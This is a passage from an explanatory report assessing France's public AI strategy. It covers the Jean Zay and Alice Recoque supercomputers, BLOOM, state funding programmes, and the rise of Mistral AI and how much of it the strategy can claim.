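But demand for Jean Zay exceeded supply after every extension, and after the latest it was more than five times supply. Jean Zay has also lost ground to the best European machines. In 2019 it had about two thirds of the power of Piz Daint in Switzerland, which had 25 petaflop/s. The American machine Summit already had 200. The European leader is now JUPITER in Germany, which EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) lists as fifth in the world. JUPITER exceeds 1,000 petaflop/s, about eight times Jean Zay's power. The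 French state has spent more on Asgard, a €600 million classified supercomputer that the armed forces inaugurated in September 2025.

The next large public machine, Alice Recoque, is named after a French computer scientist and should also exceed 1,000 petaflop/s. EuroHPC JU (2025), the European body that co-owns such machines, put the purchase price at €354.8 million. EuroHPC JU pays half, and France, the Netherlands and Greece pay the rest. The CEA, the French atomic energy commission, will host the machine south of Paris and puts the total at €554 million, including five years of operation.

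Alice Recoque is running late. In November 2025 the Cour des comptes expected construction to finish by the end of 2026, but GENCI, the public company that equips France's national computing centres, expects the machine in the second half of 2027 (*Paving the path to Alice Recoque*, 2026). GENCI also plans to install a rack of the latest chips from the American company AMD in Montpellier by the end of 2026, so that researchers can adapt their programs in advance. *Bull fabrique les supercalculateurs qui feront tourner l’IA de demain* (Leroy, 2026) reported in November that the machine needs 94 racks from the Angers factory of Bull, a manufacturer the state nationalised in March.

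The new machine will probably not end the shortage, because researchers from across Europe will share it and many will use it for simulations in fields such as climate science. It will still add to the computing power for AI, since according to the CEA it replaces an older supercomputer, Joliot-Curie, and not Jean Zay.

### BLOOM and the turn to generative AI

In 2022 an international collaboration called BigScience used Jean Zay to train BLOOM, a large language model. Such models are a form of generative AI that learns to continue a text by predicting the next word. The auditors judge that BLOOM performed about as well as GPT-3, from the American company OpenAI. They call the two models contemporaries, but GPT-3 was two years older. BLOOM therefore showed that researchers using a French public computer could match an earlier model from a leading company.

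BigScience led to no product comparable to ChatGPT. OpenAI made its chatbot by further training a language model on people's sample answers and ratings, so that it would respond to requests rather than just continue a text. It then paid to run the service for millions of users. The auditors say BigScience lacked strong leadership that could bring together a group of companies and enough money. Leadership alone might not have been enough, because OpenAI had Microsoft's capital and few people expected such demand for a chatbot.

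In late 2021 the state designed a €73 million research programme around energy-saving and embedded AI, trustworthy AI and the mathematical foundations of the field. Generative AI did not emerge as a priority from a wide consultation of scientists, even though GPT-3 had come out a year and a half earlier. The programme has done well on its own terms, with 150 researchers, 150 new doctoral students and about 90 conference papers, two thirds of them at leading conferences. Energy-saving AI was a sensible choice given French industry's strengths, but it was a mistake to leave so little room for anything else.

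In early 2023, when only one French company was working on large language models, the national coordinator changed priorities. The quickest measure was the €40 million state contribution to Jean Zay's extension, which ministers announced in June 2023 and committed that December. The first money from a €58 million call for open models and datasets was committed only in June 2024, and €9 million had been paid out a year later. Another €27 million, meant to help companies use the technology, had no recipients until summer 2025.

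The Cour des comptes still calls the change of course a success. About ten French companies emerged within months, working on text, images, video, voice and software agents. France came first in Europe for generative AI in several rankings, ahead of the United Kingdom. French AI start-ups of all kinds raised nearly €2 billion in 2024.

### Mistral AI and the question of credit

The best known of these companies is Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that it raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of about €21 billion, and expected to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. Euronews (2026) puts its spending on data centres at €4 billion, almost 90 times the cost of Jean Zay's last extension. French success depends heavily on this one company. The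 round made up more than a third of what French technology start-ups had raised so far that year, according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026).

Mistral's largest model, Mistral Large 4, appeared in October 2026. The news report *La start-up française Mistral AI dévoile un aperçu de Mistral Large 4* says it was trained for two months on about 4,000 Nvidia GPUs. By comparison, Jean Zay's last extension added 1,456 GPUs. The model is open-weight, meaning customers can download it and run it on their own computers. At the launch, Mistral said the model was well ahead of any other open-weight model from the United States or Europe. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) places it close to the big Chinese models but judges that it cannot rival those of Anthropic and OpenAI and is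 expensive to run.

Mistral appeals to customers partly because it offers the independence that Villani wanted. In June 2026 the United States limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, describes Mistral's sales pitch to businesses that fear losing access to closed AI. But Mistral's independence is limited, since it trains on American chips and announced in August that it would also sell a Chinese company's model.

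Little of Mistral's early funding can be attributed to the strategy. The company raised €105 million in June 2023, according to its law firm, Orrick (2026), and $415 million that December, according to Clark in The Information. Both rounds came before the state's call for open models had committed any money. The early backers included the American companies Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed and Microsoft, although Bpifrance is also a shareholder. Public computing did help, but not all of it was French. When Mistral released its first model in September 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a European supercomputer in Italy.

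The three founders owe more to French education than to the strategy. Arthur Mensch and Guillaume Lample studied at the École Polytechnique and Timothée Lacroix at the École normale supérieure, all before 2018. Mensch then did his doctorate at Inria and later joined Google DeepMind in Paris. Lample and Lacroix did theirs at Facebook's Paris laboratory, jointly with French institutions, and later helped build Meta's language model Llama.

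All three therefore came from the companies whose Paris laboratories Villani had feared. Those laboratories gave them far more computing power than a French university could offer. Villani was right about the harm to universities, which struggle to hire AI lecturers. But he underestimated the benefit of keeping researchers in Paris, even at American companies, because they could later start a company there. One company is a small sample, though, and other researchers at the same laboratories may have left France for good.

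The state can most plausibly claim to have made France an easier place to start a company. Its coordinator met the main founders in generative AI, often before they had set up a company or decided to develop it in France, and these meetings may have influenced some of them.

The strategy's contribution is easier to trace with Scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning tools from Inria that the auditors describe as the most widely used in the world. The second phase put €8 million into developing such libraries and bringing them to industry through a start-up called Probabl. But Inria first released Scikit-learn in 2010, eight years before the strategy began.
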